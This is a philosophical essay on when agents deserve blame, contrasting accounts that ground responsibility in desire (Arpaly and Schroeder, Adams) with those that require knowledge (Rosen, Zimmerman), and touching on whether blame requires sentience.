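# Blame, desire and sentience: whether an agent is responsible for what it wants, what it knows or what it feels

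## The question and the terms it needs

The theory of moral responsibility in ethics deals with when people deserve praise or blame for what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) defines the blame that interests philosophers as a reaction to something bad about a person or the person's conduct, and as what one gives up in forgiving. Outside this sense, saying that a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour can mean only that the storm caused the damage. An agent who does harm may have misunderstood the situation, or may have understood it and wanted the wrong thing. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes the agent blameworthy. They also disagree about whether the agent has to feel its desires to be blameworthy, which matters more now that people build machines that pursue goals.

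Three people each stir cyanide into a guest's tea, and each guest dies. Ada thinks the powder is sugar. Ben knows that it is cyanide and that the guest will die, but he believes the killing is permitted because he grew up in a clan whose elders taught that a family may kill anyone who insults it. Cora knows the powder is cyanide, knows the killing is wrong, and wants the guest dead.

Ada suffers from factual ignorance, because she does not know a non-moral fact about what she is doing. Ben suffers from moral ignorance, because he knows the facts but not the moral truth about them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, recent writers mostly take ignorance to be the lack of a true belief, so a person can be ignorant while feeling certain. Both Ada and Ben have a cognitive defect, which is a failure of belief, perception, reasoning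 or understanding. Ada would drop the cup if someone read her the label on the jar, and Ben, if he is as sincere as the story has it, would drop his if someone persuaded him that his elders were wrong. Cora has no cognitive defect that bears on the case. She already knows everything that anyone could tell her, and her fault is a wrongly directed desire.

Real cases are less clear-cut, because ignorance can itself be someone's fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock is still on. She remains blameworthy if she is to blame for not knowing. Suppose that a neighbour had warned Ada about rat poison in the sugar jar and she had not bothered to look. Her ignorance would then excuse her much less, and one might suspect that she failed to look because she did not much care what happened to her guests. If so,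 her fault of belief comes from a fault of desire.

### Wanting the bad and not wanting the good

The term "desire" needs to be narrowed to be useful here. Badhwar (2016), in *Comments on In Praise of Desire*, reports that the book under discussion defines an intrinsic desire as a desire for a thing, an action or a state of affairs for its own sake. Most people's desire for their children to be happy is intrinsic, whereas they want money only for what it buys.

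Cora's story leaves open which sort of desire she has. If she hates the guest and wants his death for its own sake, she has ill will, an intrinsic desire for something bad. But perhaps she bears him no grudge and stands to inherit his house. She would then want his death only as a means to a comfortable life, and wanting a comfortable life for its own sake is harmless. An ordinary person who wanted the house would also want the guest to live, and that desire would stop her. Cora's fault in this version is that she lacks that desire, or has it too weakly to matter, which philosophers call moral indifference.

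Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) builds a theory of blame on this pair. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) quotes their condition that a person is blameworthy for a wrong action to the extent that it manifests either an intrinsic desire for the wrong or bad, or an absence of intrinsic desires for the right or good. The desire or its absence has to explain the action as the agent's reason for it. If Ada happens to have a murderous wish while she reaches for the sugar, the wish does not make her blameworthy for reaching. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that an agent must act from good will to earn praise, whereas indifference, even without malice, is enough for blame.

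### Quality of will, excuses and exemptions

The idea that we blame people for the attitude behind a harm, rather than for the harm itself, owes most to the British philosopher Peter Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture usually dated 1962. In Strawson's example, if someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he does it out of contempt or malice, but only the contempt or malice will make me resent him in the way that people resent an insult. Besides the pain, I mind the quality of his will, that is, whether his conduct expresses good will towards me, ill will, or a lack of concern. Strawson extends this to bystanders, who feel indignation on the victim's behalf, and to wrongdoers, who feel guilt. All of these "reactive attitudes", as he calls them, rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of regard.

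He then asks what makes resentment go away, and sorts pleas into two groups. One contains "He didn't know", "He didn't mean to", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". Philosophers now usually call these excuses. An excuse changes how others see the injury, by showing that it was consistent with proper regard for the victim, but leaves the agent's standing unchanged. Ada has an excuse, because she took the powder for sugar. When she tells the guest's widow this and the widow believes her, the widow still grieves but no longer has reason to resent Ada for the death. She can go on treating Ada as a responsible adult, and can resent her later for something else.

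Pleas such as "He's only a child", "That's purely compulsive behaviour" and "His mind has been systematically perverted" are exemptions. They are offered as reasons to stop resenting the agent, for a time or for good, and to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which means seeing him as somebody to manage, treat, train or avoid. People who take this attitude can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love towards the agent, but not resentment or forgiveness, and they can fight him but "cannot quarrel with him".

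Ben doesn't fit neatly into either group. Strawson's explanation of how ignorance excuses concerns an agent who did not know he was causing an injury, but Ben knew he was causing one. If the elders had damaged Ben's mind, he might qualify for an exemption. In the story, however, he is an otherwise ordinary man who believes what his family taught him, and philosophers still dispute whether such a belief makes him less blameworthy.

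Strawson's exemptions include both troubles of thinking and troubles of wanting, and he does not separate the two. His examples include a man whose picture of reality is pure fantasy, another whose conduct makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, and a third who lacks any moral sense. The third example is awkward for the idea that blame responds to the quality of a person's will. A man who cares too little about others is a natural target of resentment. But if he cares less and less, until nothing moral registers with him, at some point he falls outside the moral community on Strawson's account, and the person with the worst will seems to escape blame.

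Strawson's larger aim was to answer people who think that determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, would abolish responsibility. He argues that people exempt a child or a deluded man because of some particular incapacity for ordinary relationships, not because their behaviour had causes. So Cora is not exempt merely because something caused her desire. Yet he also mentions someone "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances" as a candidate for the objective attitude, so some histories may exempt a person even though causation as such does not.

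Most later writers accept that we can blame an agent for an act only if the act reveals something about the agent. Reis-Dennis (2017) reports this agreement in *Responsibility and the shallow self* and rejects it. He thinks criticism of character, and even outbursts of anger, can be morally justified when the act reveals nothing significant about the agent's cares, judgments or will. If he is right, neither Cora's desires nor Ben's beliefs are the whole basis of blame.

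### Three senses of responsibility

Some disagreements about who is blameworthy arise because people use the word "responsible" in several senses. The American philosopher Gary Watson began to distinguish these senses in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). According to Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an agent is responsible for an action in Watson's attributability sense if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is responsible in the accountability sense if others can fairly sanction her for it.

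Luvisotto (2023), in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, quotes an example of Watson's in which someone is responsible for a choice in the attributability sense but accountable to no one for it. A woman betrays her own ideals by taking a dull, secure job over a riskier one that might have enriched her life. Her friends may think the choice cowardly, and that judgment is about her, since the choice came from her own ends. But her career is her own business, so she owes them no apology and it would be absurd for them to punish her.

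Altehenger and colleagues describe blame without sanctions or resentment as a negative judgment of the agent together with disapproval of the conduct. One can judge Cora cruel and disapprove of what she did without feeling angry or taking any view on whether she should go to prison. They note that several prominent theorists regard even psychopaths as blameworthy in this sense. This partly resolves the difficulty about Strawson's man without moral sense, because others can correctly judge him callous even if resenting him is pointless or unfair.

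Accountability requires more than attributability. As Luvisotto explains Watson's reasoning, holding people to account means imposing demands on them, which raises a question of fairness. It seems unfair to sanction someone for breaking a norm she could not have kept, so on the usual view she must have had control over the act and been aware of both the act and the norm. Whether responsibility depends on desire or cognition may therefore vary with the sense of responsibility. What Ben's act reveals about his regard for the guest could settle whether it is attributable to him, while his accountability might still depend on whether he could have known better.

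David Shoemaker added a further sense, answerability, in 2011. An agent is answerable for something if others can sensibly ask her to justify it. They can ask Cora why she poisoned the tea, and they can ask Ben, who would have a long answer. Nobody can sensibly ask a tall man to justify his height. As Smith (2012) reports in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker separates answerability from attributability with the example of a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. Her love shows something deep about her, but it rests on no reasons and no reason would change it, so Shoemaker thinks others cannot sensibly ask her to justify it.

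Smith rejects the whole division and holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She suspects that the mother does have reasons, in her history with her son, but admits that she cannot prove it and that examples will not settle the matter. Her better argument concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder, which explains a great deal of how a sufferer treats other people. If attributability only means that some feature of a person explains her motives and attitudes, the sufferer is responsible for the disorder's effects. Yet people do not call a sufferer a coward for being unable to leave the house, and someone who has done so takes it back on hearing of the illness. This counts against a loose definition of attributability. It is less clearly an objection to a definition like Arpaly and Schroeder's, which requires the act to manifest what the agent intrinsically wants or fails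 to want, although compulsion is a hard case for them too.

Smith also thinks that accountability is answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, though she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, he has several affairs, and she goes after him with a golf club. Shoemaker finds a different sense of responsibility in each story, while Smith thinks George must answer for both failings and that one is simply larger than the other. Even if Smith is right, the three terms can still be useful, because they let us ask whether an argument supports judging an agent, questioning him or punishing him.

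### Feeling, experience and blame

Two more terms are easy to confuse. A creature has phenomenal consciousness if it has experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be that creature. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure, pain, relief or dread. Everything sentient is phenomenally conscious. The reverse may not hold, since one can imagine a mind that sees colours and hears sounds without finding any of them pleasant or unpleasant. (Many people use "sentient" loosely for any conscious being, so it is worth checking which they mean.)

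An account of responsibility is independent of sentience if an agent could meet all its conditions for blame without ever feeling anything good or bad. On such an account, feelings are not what makes an agent blameworthy, even if every blameworthy agent so far has been a human being with feelings.

An account's wording doesn't always show whether it passes this test. Arpaly and Schroeder's condition mentions desires but not feelings, so whether it passes depends on what a desire is, and some philosophers identify desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Shoemaker understands caring as a disposition to have certain emotions, so his account requires feeling if emotions have to be felt. Accountability may also require sentience, if a sanction has to be something the agent can suffer from. An account can also require consciousness without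 requiring sentience. Some philosophers trace all blame to an act that the agent consciously believed was wrong when doing it, and a mind could perhaps have that thought without it feeling good or bad.

Whether someone must feel anything to deserve blame is a separate question from whether other people must feel anything to blame them. On emotional theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Strawson, to blame someone is to respond with an emotion such as resentment. George Sher objects that people can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything much about him. R. Jay Wallace replies that they are then only judging him blameworthy.

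Two questions remain. The first is whether blame tracks desire or cognition. Ben and Cora did the same thing with the same grasp of the facts. If blame tracks cognition, Ben's false moral belief may relieve him of blame that Cora still deserves. If it tracks desire, his blame depends on how much the guest's life mattered to him, whatever his elders had taught him. The second question is whether the desire must be felt. A different Cora might pursue the guest's death just as knowingly and steadily, but feel no hatred while she plans it and no satisfaction when he dies. Her conduct would be outwardly the same, and the same goal would explain it.

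## The view that blame follows what an agent wants

One argument for tying blame to desire starts from how lightly people treat honest mistakes. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume imagines a man who wrongly believes that a distant fruit is delicious and tries to reach it by a method that cannot work. Hume thinks that false beliefs can mislead action only in these two ways, because reasoning can only show an agent something he would want or a means to what he already wants. Nobody thinks worse of the man's character for either error, and he is, in Hume's words, "more to be lamented than blam'd".

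Ada made this kind of mistake. She wanted to sweeten the tea and falsely believed the powder would do it. Hume calls such errors "commonly" innocent, so Ada could still be blamed if she had carelessly ignored her neighbour's warning.

Hume argued against philosophers who held that virtue consists in conformity to reason. If they were right, vice would be a kind of error, and it would not matter whether the error concerned an apple or a kingdom, or whether the person could have avoided it. All vices would also be equally bad, since agreement with reason does not come in degrees. Hume allows that a mistake about right and wrong, like Ben's, may be "a species of immorality", but only a secondary one. Ben can be mistaken about whether he may kill a guest only if the killing is already right or wrong, so his mistake cannot be what makes it wrong. Hume does not settle here how much to blame Ben.

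Without the two errors, what remains behind an action is a passion, meaning what the agent wanted, loved or hated. The man with the fruit wanted a pleasant taste, which is harmless, and Cora wanted someone to die. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume writes that when people praise actions they consider only the motives behind them. (When he makes vice depend "only on the will and appetite", he is stating something his opponents would have to accept, rather than making the same claim himself.) He also held that desires cannot be contrary to reason, but one can reject that and still think people blame the desire rather than the error.

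### Blame for what nobody chose

Hume excuses mistakes of fact partly because they are involuntary, but desires are mostly involuntary too. Cora cannot stop hating the guest just by deciding to, so if lack of choice excuses Ada, it seems it should excuse Cora too.

Robert Merrihew Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, denies that lack of choice excuses people in this way. He begins with Jesus's saying that anyone who is angry with his brother without cause is liable to judgment, and he thinks ordinary moral opinion agrees. People blame one another for unjust anger, jealousy, contempt and lack of concern. Yet these states are not under voluntary control as Adams defines it. He counts an action as directly within a person's control if she would do it right away when, and only when, she fully tried to. People can usually stand up just by trying, but they usually can't stop being angry that way.

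Adams argues that people blame attitudes such as anger and contempt themselves, not just the conduct they lead to. His example is a self-righteous man who has wronged a woman about as much as she has wronged him, although her offences are plain to see and his behaviour is almost faultless. His fault is that he behaves well because he wants to be in the right against her, and he would hate to lose that position. We can't blame him instead for consenting to this motive by acting on it, since nobody thinks he should have chosen not to do his duty. He can't escape the fault by choosing to act differently either, because he would be insincere if he acted humble and openly superior if he didn't.

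Another response is to call desires voluntary. Medieval philosophers did this because they counted love and hate as acts of the will. Adams regards this as partly a matter of terminology. Most modern thinkers who say that people are accountable only for what is voluntary mean what people can control, and calling a desire voluntary doesn't give anyone control over it.

Adams thinks the most common view among philosophers who write on the subject is that a person is to blame for a bad state of mind only so far as her own earlier choices produced it or let it grow. On this view, Cora's fault is that she failed to manage her hatred. Adams tests the view on someone who discovers that she is ungrateful to a benefactor who has made great sacrifices for her. She resents the help because she hates to be in anyone's debt. It is hard to find an earlier choice for which she is to blame. She may have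 behaved coldly towards the benefactor, but she did so because she was already ungrateful. She may have failed to fight her ingratitude, but she did not know about it, and nobody blames a householder for not treating termites he had no reason to suspect. Perhaps she should have known, but the likely reason she did not is that she cared more about thinking well of herself than about the truth, and she never chose that fault either.

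Even when someone has made a guilty choice, it can be too small to account for the blame. Adams describes someone who imprudently stays in a bad situation and becomes embittered and full of racist resentment. Staying was at worst a bad gamble, and people object chiefly to the racism. Adams adds that whether efforts at self-improvement deserve credit depends on their motive. A man would deserve no credit for struggling to shed his contempt for others if he only wanted to see whether he could.

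The ingratitude case is persuasive, but it does not show that every bad attitude arises this way. Someone who knowingly feeds a grudge for years has made identifiable choices, and those choices may add to the blame.

Critics have often objected to Adams that this is unfair to people whose bad motives come from heredity or upbringing and who fight them bravely. He replies that such people may be no less deserving on the whole, since they earn praise for the struggle as well as blame for the motive. He thinks others may reproach someone for an attitude ("You don't really feel sorry for what you've done!") but the state may punish only voluntary conduct, though he admits that he is not sure why. In Watson's terms, he defends more than a private judgment of character but less than full accountability.

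He also needs to limit which unchosen states people are responsible for, because nobody is to blame for a broken arm or a poor ear for music. He tentatively suggests that people are responsible for a state of mind if it is directed at something and responds to data rich enough for them to appreciate its moral significance. Contempt for a neighbour meets this condition, but hunger does not. A state that meets it may still be innocent. Someone who wakes up wanting to go to the beach when she ought to go to work has an inconvenient desire, but not a blameworthy one. A desire to do violence to people, however, would be reprehensible even in an executioner whose job was morally right, because the executioner wants something bad for its own sake. This idea is also central to Arpaly and Schroeder's account.

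### Arpaly and Schroeder's principle

Arpaly and Schroeder hold people blameworthy for a wrong action "to the extent that" it manifests ill will or moral indifference. Their exact wording, which Altehenger and colleagues reproduce, is more precise. The desire, or the missing desire, may concern all of what is wrong or right, or only part of it. The agent must have its object "correctly conceptualized", and the action must manifest the desire or its absence "through being rationalized by it".

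The principle covers only wrong actions. If a man hates his neighbour but never acts on it, the principle gives no grounds for blaming him, whereas Adams would blame him for the hatred.

A desire rationalizes an action if it makes sense of the action as something the agent had a reason to do. Cora's desire for the guest's death makes sense of the poisoning in this way, whereas a murderous wish that Ada merely happened to have would not. It is less obvious how an absence of desire could rationalize anything. Altehenger and colleagues give the example of Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit and comes upon a man lying in a dark, narrow lane. He works out that stopping would lose him time and that nobody would find out if he drove on, so he drives over the man. His reason is the desire for money, which is harmless in itself. But driving on makes sense to him only because he wants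 nothing that would give him a reason to stop. If he had wanted the man to live, the same facts would have given him a much stronger reason to stop, so an explanation of why he drove on has to mention the missing desire.

The phrase "correctly conceptualized" is there because people can want a good thing under the wrong description. The right description depends on which moral theory is true, and Arpaly and Schroeder do not say which one is. If acts are right because they make people happy, then a person of good will wants people to be happy, and she need not think of this as "right". Wanting to do whatever one's elders command would not count as good will, even if the elders happened to command only good things.

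Someone who wants all of what is right, so described, has complete good will, and someone who wants part of it has partial good will. Nomy Arpaly, in *Featured Philosop-her*, an online profile of her work, suggests that one part of morality concerns fairness and another concerns people's wellbeing, and that neither reduces to the other. If she is right, a nurse devoted to her patients' comfort who sees nothing wrong in letting her friends jump the queue has partial good will. Ill will can be partial too, as when a man wants to see others humiliated but not dead.

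The phrase "to the extent that" makes blame a matter of degree. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly considers several explanations of why Jeanne is rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If Jeanne comes from a place where "shut up" is an ordinary phrase, and has never met anyone who minds it, she has hurt him by accident. If she wanted to let off steam after a long day and did not care about the likely effect on Joseph, she is blameworthy. If she was rude because she enjoys making people suffer, she is more blameworthy. So ill will is worse than indifference when other things are equal, but often they are not. For example, someone indifferent enough to kill for profit is much worse than a boss who enjoys unnerving his staff.

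Arpaly holds that the less moral concern an agent would have needed to do the right thing, the more indifference the agent shows by failing to do it. Acting charitably takes little concern when one is cheerful and a good deal when one is grieving, so a cheerful person who fails to do it shows more indifference. This is why people accept stress as an excuse for minor wrongs. Arpaly applies the same measure to people who did not hide Jews from the Nazis. Perhaps morality required them to, but doing so took such rare concern that someone who failed shows hardly any indifference and is not particularly blameworthy.

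Arpaly uses "concern" to mean an intrinsic desire, and she warns against judging its strength by how strongly the agent feels it at the moment. A thirsty woman may feel her desire for a soda far more intensely than her concern for her friends, even though she cares more about her friends.

### Huckleberry Finn

The principle does not mention what the agent believes about right and wrong. The best-known argument for leaving this out is based on Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy from the slave-owning South, befriends Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and travels with him on a raft. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to do it. When he gets the chance, he can't. He accuses himself of weakness and decides that, since being good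 is so hard, he might as well stay bad.

Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgment akrasia, or weakness of will. Arpaly calls it inverse akrasia when the act is right. Whether Huck deserves praise depends on what moved him. Arpaly reports that Jonathan Bennett takes him to be merely soft-hearted, a boy who cannot bear to see a man in chains. On that reading, he does something good by accident. Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever putting the thought into words, because he has spent so much time with Jim, who shares his language, ignorance and superstitions. At one point he surprises himself by apologising to Jim. If he is reluctant to betray Jim because Jim is a person, he is acting for the reason that makes his action right, and he deserves praise even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

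The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Huck might simply have had an intrinsic desire never to turn a friend in to the authorities. He would deserve no praise for that desire on the book's account, since a friend might be planning something dreadful that the authorities would prevent. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore suggest that Huck wants everybody to be treated with respect.

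Readers can dispute this picture of Huck. In the last chapters of the novel he goes along with a long, pointless game of Tom Sawyer's that prolongs Jim's captivity, which fits badly with the claim that he sees Jim as an equal. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) questions whether he is a case of inverse akrasia and argues for moral incapacity instead. But Arpaly's argument requires only that a boy like the one she describes is possible and would deserve credit, so it does not depend on her reading of Twain being right.

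How much credit Huck would deserve depends on how deep his concern goes. Arpaly contrasts him with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who had frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he blamed on fatigue and stress and easily overcame. If Goebbels had been too tired to resist one evening and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he would have acted against his best judgment, and perhaps for the same reason as Huck. But he would deserve almost no praise, because compassion he could usually brush aside was shallow.

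Arpaly also argues that wanting to do the right thing is not enough to deserve praise. She imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, and he refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. He deserves no praise, since her being Jewish is not what would make killing her wrong. Philosophers say that Ron cares about morality *de dicto*, meaning he wants to do whatever counts as right, while Huck cares about it *de re*, meaning he cares about the things that in fact make actions right. Arpaly sees nothing good in Ron's kind of concern.

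### The sincere wrongdoer

Unlike Huck, who does right while believing that it is wrong, Ben kills while believing that it is permissible. If Huck's false moral beliefs do not cancel his praise, it would be odd if Ben's cancelled his blame. Arpaly holds that moral ignorance does not excuse wrongdoing. Ada's factual ignorance does excuse her, because even someone who cared about her guests as much as anyone could might mistake cyanide for sugar. Ben knew that the guest would die, and for someone who cared enough about the guest's life, that would have been a reason to stop.

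Some sincere wrongdoers can still be worse than others. Suppose that Ben's elders had taught him that he must kill the guest, and that he wept as he stirred the tea. By Arpaly's measure, he would show less indifference than a cousin who was glad to do it. But his sense of duty wouldn't count in his favour, just as Ron's doesn't.

Adams reaches a similar verdict, but he gives belief a larger role. He is answering Alan Donagan, who held that ignorance is culpable only if it comes from negligence. According to Donagan, an officer trained at Sandhurst is to blame for not understanding his duty to civilians, but one brought up from childhood in the Hitler Youth might not be. Adams thinks it is fitting to reproach the second officer for his beliefs, however he came by them. If the officer is a victim of his education, he has a claim to mercy but is still to blame. He also had the data he needed,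 because he knew that the civilians were human beings. Adams adds the case of a professional moralist who spends a lifetime refining an inhuman system of ethics that suits his misanthropy. The moralist is to blame for his errors, though he can hardly have been careless.

Adams thinks the officer's belief that certain people lack rights is part of his contempt for them and as vicious as the rest of it. Arpaly and Schroeder instead hold that whether he is blameworthy for an action depends on what he wants or fails to want. Suppose another officer holds the same belief but spares the civilians because, like Huck, he cares about them despite his principles. Adams can still blame him for the belief, while Arpaly and Schroeder can consider him a good man despite his terrible views.

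Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) offer some evidence on what other people think in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*. They gave students at Bowling Green State University stories about JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo is a dictator who has people tortured on a whim and whose way of life reflects his deepest values. The students rated his blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average rating was 5.8 among students who read nothing about his upbringing and 4.77 among those who read that he had grown up in a country entirely cut off from the outside world, with his sadistic father as his model. The difference was statistically significant.

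On average, the students did not excuse the second JoJo, since 4 on the scale meant "somewhat blameworthy". But they blamed him less than the first, although the two stories describe the same conduct and values. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that only the agent's desires matter. Perhaps the students took the second JoJo to be less malicious, or let pity lower their ratings. We cannot tell from the averages. They are still useful because, as Faraci and Shoemaker observe in *Huck vs. Jojo*, many philosophers have simply assumed what people's intuitions about Huck and JoJo are.

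### Whims and carelessness

According to "real self" views, people are responsible only for actions that depend on their deepest desires or values. Faraci and Shoemaker list whims and negligence among the standard objections to these views. Arpaly and Schroeder's account is similar, but it does not require the agent to reflect on a desire or endorse it.

The view can therefore explain whims fairly easily. In an example from Arpaly, a charity's phone call wakes a woman on a Sunday morning. She thinks "Oh, why not?" and donates, but she wouldn't have if her credit card had been too far from the bed. She acts for a moral reason, but her concern is shallow, so she deserves little praise. The same reasoning can apply to wrongs done on a whim. A man who scratches a stranger's car as he walks past may have no lasting wish to harm anyone, but he is to blame because he cared too little about the owner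 to resist a passing impulse.

Negligence is harder for this view to explain. The pilot who begins take-off with the gust lock on has failed to notice it. She does not want to crash, and she is not weighing her passengers' lives against anything. Arpaly's account suggests a reply: what people notice depends partly on what they care about. A bird-lover notices the bird on the roof, and someone who cares about other people is more likely to notice that a colleague is in distress or that a joke might offend. So a failure to notice can reveal a lack of concern. Adams makes a similar point about failing to recognise another person's feelings. He thinks that how much someone should blame himself for this depends much more on whether he has the respect and concern he ought to have than on whether he was trying to notice.

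That reply works for a host who never wonders what is in the jar because her guests don't matter much to her. It is less convincing for a pilot who cares enormously about her passengers and misses the lock after a bad night. Arpaly says only that caring makes people more likely to notice things, other things being equal, and she admits that deficient perception and deficient motivation are hard to tell apart. For example, a spouse who ignores the dust may not see it or may not care about it. If tiredness alone explains the pilot's lapse, she is not blameworthy on this view, however many people die. Some will accept this and say that she should retrain but nobody should resent her. Anyone who still blames her has reason to think that blame sometimes depends on a standard of care rather than on the agent's desires.

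Another difficulty is that Arpaly and Schroeder's principle is worded to cover actions that a desire, or the lack of one, rationalizes, and no one overlooks a lock for a reason. They could say that the pilot's indifference also shaped something she did on purpose, such as skipping the checklist. If it didn't, they seem to need a looser principle.

### Unwanted and compulsive desires

A kleptomaniac steals because she wants to, but many people would hesitate to blame her as they would an ordinary thief. As Faraci and Shoemaker explain, real self theorists say that the desire is not truly hers because it does not depend on her deepest self. Harry Frankfurt located the real self in a person's desires about her own desires, so for him, whether the urge to steal is truly hers depends on whether she wants to be moved by it. Arpaly and Schroeder cannot say this, because they praise Huck for acting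 on his best motive even though he rejects it.

They had a substitute in an earlier paper. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, made praise and blame depend on how well the motive fits into the agent's whole personality, which means how deep it is and how little it conflicts with her other deep beliefs and desires. An urge to steal that clashes with most of what a woman cares about would then count against her less. (*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* goes further and urges philosophers who base responsibility on quality of will to stop talking about real selves altogether.)

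Addiction is a harder case, because an addict's desire may be very strong and have a large place in her life. Arpaly and Schroeder raise the problem themselves, according to the review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They identify desires with states of the brain's reward system, and they accept, based on research, that addictive drugs artificially stimulate the brain's dopamine signal, so the desire for a drug can keep growing even when the drug brings little pleasure. One parent might leave infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, and another might do it to watch a football match. Both deserve criticism, but people probably think somewhat less badly of the addict. The account appears to imply that the addict is more to blame, because her desire for the drug greatly exceeds any desire to do the right thing.

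Arpaly and Schroeder reply that the addict's desire is weaker than it looks. They think habit drives much of the behaviour, and disappointed expectations of reward produce cravings out of proportion to the desire. The reviewer objects that tics are pure habit, and people overcome them rather easily once they notice them, which is not true of addiction. Habit also does not seem to make cruelty more excusable. Finally, the reviewer thinks a craving is simply what a strong desire is like when it goes unsatisfied.

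Arpaly's measure of indifference suggests a better reply, which allows the addict's desire to be as strong as it seems. Giving up a football match takes very little concern for one's children, while giving up cocaine may take a great deal, so the addict's failure shows less indifference. But the same reasoning would partly excuse anyone with a strong enough desire, including a man so greedy that only a saint's concern for human life could have kept him from killing for an inheritance. Few people would want to give him even a partial excuse.

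The reviewer suggests that the addict's desire overwhelms self-control, whereas the football fan had too little self-control to begin with. This might also separate the addict from the greedy man, if greed does not overwhelm self-control in the same way. But blame would then depend partly on a person's capacity for self-control, not only on what the person wants.

This raises the question of fairness that Adams also faced. In a 2006 book, Arpaly compares judging someone blameworthy to judging him a lousy artist. Either judgment is warranted if the evidence supports it, whether or not he could have been better. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that blame goes beyond finding fault because it also demands reasonable regard, and we have to ask whether that demand is justified when someone cannot meet it. Arpaly denies that "ought" always implies "can". She argues that people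 ought not to believe certain things, although nobody can simply choose what to believe, and thinks moral requirements may work the same way. The reviewer is sympathetic but wants more argument, because criticising a belief as irrational seems different from criticising an action as wrong. If the analogy fails, desires could still determine whether the addict is callous, but whether others may resent her would also depend on whether she was able to do better.

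## The view that blame requires knowledge or the capacity for it

People excuse Ada because she did not know what was in the jar, and they excuse her much less if she ignored a warning about it. Some philosophers think that applying this practice consistently would also excuse Ben and most other people who do wrong. On their view, even an agent with a bad desire is to blame only if she knows that the act is wrong or is to blame for not knowing.

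*Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999), a set of notes for a later paper, describes a walker, Ed, who strays onto private land. If Ed carelessly misses clear signs along the boundary, he is to blame for his ignorance and therefore for trespassing. If he watches for signs and still misses them, he is to blame for neither the ignorance nor the trespass. He could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office before setting out, but nobody requires that of walkers. So Ed's excuse depends on whether he took the care he owed to others, and he can be excused even if he could have found out the truth.

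### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman in 1997, and Gideon Rosen in papers of 2003 and 2004, used this rule in an argument that threatens most blame. The argument relies on a distinction that FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, explains with two examples. A robber who shoots a bank teller is normally to blame for the shooting itself, so he is originally responsible for it. A doctor who gives the wrong medicine because she never learned the relevant facts is at most derivatively responsible. That means she is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for something earlier that led to it. The argument then goes as follows:

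1. Someone who does wrong from ignorance, whether factual or moral, is not originally responsible for the act. She is blameworthy for it only if she is blameworthy for her ignorance.
2. People do not directly control what they believe. So she is blameworthy for her ignorance only if it stems from an earlier act or omission for which she is blameworthy, such as failing to check a label.
3. When she failed to check, either she knew that she was doing wrong or she didn't. If she didn't, steps 1 and 2 apply to that failure as well, and her blameworthiness depends on something earlier still.
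4. Her history does not go back forever. So if she is blameworthy at all, it is because of something she did in full knowledge that it was wrong.

In an example of Rosen's that FitzPatrick discusses, a doctor orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because she forgot to double-check the patient's chart. It did not occur to her to check, so she also made that omission in ignorance. If she knew that she often forgot such things, she should have arranged for someone to back her up, and perhaps she knowingly put this off to avoid embarrassment. But if she had never had such a lapse before, then on this argument there is nothing in her past to blame her for.

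Step 4 is demanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the argument require the agent to consciously believe, as she acts, that the act is wrong. Rosen also requires her to believe that she has most reason not to do it. Philosophers call acting against such a conscious judgment clear-eyed akrasia. A man who admits that lying to his wife is immoral, but thinks his own convenience matters more, would not meet Rosen's requirement.

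Zimmerman and Levy think that clear-eyed akrasia is rarer than people suppose, especially when the wrong is a failure to inform oneself. People seldom think "I really ought to look into this" and then consciously decide not to. In 2004, Rosen worried mainly that we can never be confident that clear-eyed akrasia has occurred. Someone who gives in to temptation may first persuade himself that the act is all right, and even he will find it hard to tell this from acting against his judgment. FitzPatrick mentions Eric Poehlman, a University of Vermont scientist who told a court that altering his data had come to seem right to him because people in his laboratory depended on him for their salaries.

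FitzPatrick thinks Rosen exaggerates this difficulty. He says he often knows he shouldn't be eating a large bowl of ice cream as he digs into it. People can feel guilty during an act, which would be odd if they thought they were acting well, and some admit afterwards that they knew better. Attempts to hide an act are weaker evidence, since Poehlman may have hidden what he did only because he knew others would object.

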